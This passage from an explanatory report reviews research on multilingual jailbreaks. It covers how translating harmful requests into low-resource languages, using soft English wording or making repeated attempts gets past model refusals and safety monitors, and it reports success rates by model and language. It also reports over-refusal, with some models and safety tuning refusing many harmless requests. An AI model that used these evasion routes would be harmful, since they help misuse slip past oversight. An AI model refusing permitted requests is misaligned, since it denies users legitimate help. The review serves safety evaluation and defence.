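| All four | 0.9% | 3.8% |

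Each percentage covers only requests that got through the steps above it, so multiplying them gives the last row. An attack in the rare language is about four times as likely to succeed. If only 10% of the answers in that language were useful, the advantage would disappear.

Researchers usually measure these steps in separate tests, and multiplying the results can give a very wrong estimate of how often attacks succeed. Suppose translation garbles 50 of 100 requests so badly that they look harmless. The model answers all 50 and the monitor passes them, but the answers are useless. The model gives useful answers to 5 of the 50 clear requests, and the monitor misses 10 of the 50, including 1 of those 5. Separate tests would show that 50% of requests keep their meaning, the model answers 55% and the monitor misses 60%. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 16.5%, when the true rate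 is 1%.

Multiplying the model's answer rate by the monitor's miss rate can also underestimate how many requests get past both, because soft wording helps a request past each of them. Karne's attention probe missed 55% of indirect requests overall but 78% of those that the model answered. As a result, 41% of indirect requests got past both the model and the probe, whereas multiplying the overall rates would give 29%.

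An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With the invented figures, an attacker who makes 20 attempts would succeed at least once 17% of the time in English and 54% of the time in the rare language. But each attempt also gives the monitor another chance to catch the attacker. Suppose the operator closes an account at the first flag, and the monitor flags 80% of all attempts in English and 30% in the rare language. The attacker would then succeed before losing the account about 1% of the time in English and 11% in the rare language, so the blind spot would matter more than it does for a single attempt.

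Few operators could be that strict. At a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless user who sent 100 messages would have a 63% chance of losing their account. Attackers can also open new accounts.

### Translation attacks in 2023

Two studies from 2023 found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages often got past the refusals of models at the time. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and had people label GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 engaged with 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. Translation cost two cents per 1,000 characters.

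The best-known figure from this study, a 79% success rate, counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four low-resource languages, while the English rate is based on only one attempt per request. A fairer comparison is the 11% that Yong and colleagues found for four high-resource languages combined. If the four low-resource attempts had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%, so switching languages helped nearly as much as independent attempts would have.

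*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, the prompt set that Zhang and colleagues later used. Native speakers translated its 315 prompts into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. ChatGPT's rates were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%.

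These rates are much lower than those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The two studies used different prompts and languages, and Deng and colleagues mostly relied on GPT-4 to grade translated answers. An attacker who tried all nine languages on GPT-4 would have succeeded at least once for 27% of the prompts. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the same average rate would have produced at least 42%, so the same prompts must often have worked in several languages.

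### What has changed since then

Some open models now refuse almost all harmful requests in dozens of languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 harmful English requests into a test in 60 languages. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer and the share of closely matched harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Harmful answers, original English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
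|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus (70B) | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

A company that tested Olmo only in English would have found no problem, but Llama was more vulnerable in English. gpt-oss is hard to attack partly because it refuses so many requests, but Qwen3.5 has the same attack success rate and refuses far fewer harmless requests.

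Averaged across languages, a smaller Olmo model, with 7 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 21.5% of requests. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned it on refusals and harmless answers in many languages, then trained it to prefer the better of its own answers. This cut the rate to 2.9%, and the model improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others. After training, however, it refused 19.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.7%, and its accuracy on a maths test fell from 83.0% to 76.2%. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

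The measured attack success rates may be too low in rare languages because a version of gpt-oss-safeguard graded the answers, and on UbuntuGuard that monitor did worse on conversations in African languages than in English. Two judges from another model family confirmed the direction of the main results on 5,000 answers, which supports the broad pattern but not the rate in each language. Repeated attempts also matter, since the test included several versions of each request and scoring only one per template would have missed roughly half of the templates that produced a harmful answer in at least one version.

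*TukaBench* separates refusals from "deflections", in which the model neither refuses nor gives the requested help, usually because it seems not to have understood. Averaged over 16 models, the rate of harmful answers was 16% in English and 17% in six African languages. Refusals fell from 78% to 63%, and deflections rose from 6% to 20%. On this evidence, irrelevant or confused answers replaced most of the lost refusals, and such answers are of little use to an attacker.

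However, that average combines two kinds of prompt. Most of the prompts concern African settings, and people wrote many of them specifically for the test, keeping those that GPT-5.2 did not easily refuse. Models often answered these in English too, which left less room for an increase. The 100 prompts that translators took directly from an existing English benchmark show a much larger effect of language:

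| Model | Harmful answers, English | Average of seven African languages | Highest African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 8% (Yoruba) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 10% (isiXhosa) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 14% (Igbo) |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 8% | 16% (Yoruba) |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 22% (Amharic) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 18% | 29% (Chichewa) |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | 30% (Yoruba) |
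| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 58% (Yoruba) |

Translation alone therefore still works fairly often on some models released long after 2023. The differences for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are small enough to be due to chance in any one language.

An LLM judge graded these answers, and it may have been too lenient. Native speakers also labelled five models' answers to 50 harmful prompts in six of the languages, and classed 33% as harmful. Over the whole set of prompts, the LLM judge classed about 18% of the same models' answers as harmful on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the prompts differ, but the native speakers classed 26% of GPT-5.2's answers as harmful, which is a reason not to rely on its low rates in the table.

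A model's safety can also vary much more between languages under attack than on plain requests. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested two older models in ten languages. Without an attack, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3% to 8% of requests, depending on the language, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 1.5% to 6%. With one type of adversarial prompt, GPT-4o's rate was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali, and Sonnet 4's was zero in English and 47.5% in Swahili. With another type, GPT-4o's rates were high in every language, so the effect of language depends on the attack as well as the model.

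### Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, published the brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The Forum is concerned that companies test for these risks mostly in English, while attackers also work in other languages. Some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages, so English tests could understate what a model can provide.

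The Forum writes that safety can get worse outside English, but that it "remains unclear" whether the cause is the model, the classifiers around it, or both. It therefore wants companies to test the model and the finished product separately. Its main evidence for the decline is two studies discussed earlier, by Zhang and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues. Neither measured a separate monitor, so the Forum has good reason to be unsure of the cause.

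No company can test thoroughly in more than 7,000 languages, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of coverage:

- **High-priority languages** would get full capability tests. Companies would choose these by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families.
- **Additional languages** would get basic capability tests.
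- **Low-resource languages** would get a minimum level of safety and targeted research.

The Forum recommends covering more languages in tests of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can use any language. Ranking languages by number of speakers makes sense for protecting ordinary users, but an attacker might do best in the least-tested languages.

The Forum also wants companies to measure uplift, which is how much more a model lets someone do than they could with other resources. Refusal rates don't measure this. If a model answers a technical question in Swahili, but anyone could find the same information with a Swahili web search, the answer breaks the company's policy but provides little uplift. The Forum therefore calls for web-search baselines in each language, and for graders with native fluency and expertise in the relevant science or in cybersecurity. Such graders are scarce, which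 helps explain why tests in these domains are mostly in English.

### Reasons to doubt the threat

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce GPT-4's 43% success rate in Scots Gaelic and found its answers generally vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that includes the quality of the answer:

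score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375, although a simple count of non-refusals would treat it as a complete success. On 1,361 answers that people had rated from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, counting non-refusals overestimated the average by 0.48.

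Attacks can also lower the quality of a model's answers. Souly and colleagues tested 37 methods on a model without safety training, which had no reason to refuse, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the methods best at avoiding refusals tended to reduce performance. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths. Attacks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The loss varies between attacks, so it can't be assumed for every translated request.

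Attackers may also have no reason to use a language other than English. Zhang and colleagues found some configurations least safe in English, and Oppong and colleagues saw the clearest harmful compliance from AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, in response to English prompts. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that a single translated request was ineffective against several commercial models. Longer conversations were more effective, with success rates of 53% to 84% in English and 42% to 71% in Kiswahili (Swahili).

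Soft wording in English may be a bigger weakness than the use of any other language, since it takes no effort and doesn't require the model to write in a language it knows poorly. In Karne's tests, softly worded requests often got past both the protected model and the monitors.

Developers also use defences beyond refusals and a single monitor. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, which limits how useful an answer can be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes classifiers on the general version and looser safeguards for approved users. The company reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It also warns that output quality varies by language, which disadvantages attackers as well as ordinary users.

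### Why the gaps could still matter

Attackers who can choose the best method may succeed even when average scores are low. Souly and colleagues found that most of their 37 methods worked poorly, but picking the best one for each request gave an average score of 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o. The same applies to choosing a language. The adversarial prompt that worked on 82% of requests to GPT-4o in Bengali averaged only 28% across the ten languages.

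The loss of quality is also likely to shrink as models improve, so developers can't rely on it to prevent harm. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) attributes the low scores of some attacks to models' weak command of rare languages and warns that these attacks may become more dangerous as models learn those languages better. In a possible example from TukaBench, deflections on locally written Amharic prompts fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Grok 4.3 gave fewer harmful answers in most of the other languages, so better understanding doesn't always make a model less safe.

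Better translation could have a similar effect. When Marx and Dunaiski used human testers instead of automated attacks, the average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. They concluded that translation quality was the critical factor, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The gains they report for the four African languages average only 11.5 points, so if the overall figure weights every language equally, English, which needs no translation, must have gained more. The human testers were probably better at attacking as well as at translating.

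Many people who might misuse a model already speak a language that its monitor handles badly, so they wouldn't need to translate their requests and would avoid the translation errors that weaken many published attacks. The safety gap between languages also persists. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a recent study of 12 Indic languages in which safety consistently fell as the amount of available data fell.

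Additional defences help most when they don't share the monitor's blind spot, but Karne found that other classifiers often do. Passing risky queries to a weaker model has the same problem if a classifier must first recognise them as risky. Checking who may use the least restricted version of a model doesn't depend on the language of the request, but the general version still relies on its refusals and classifiers. A classifier's blind spot matters more when the model's refusals are less reliable, and in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.
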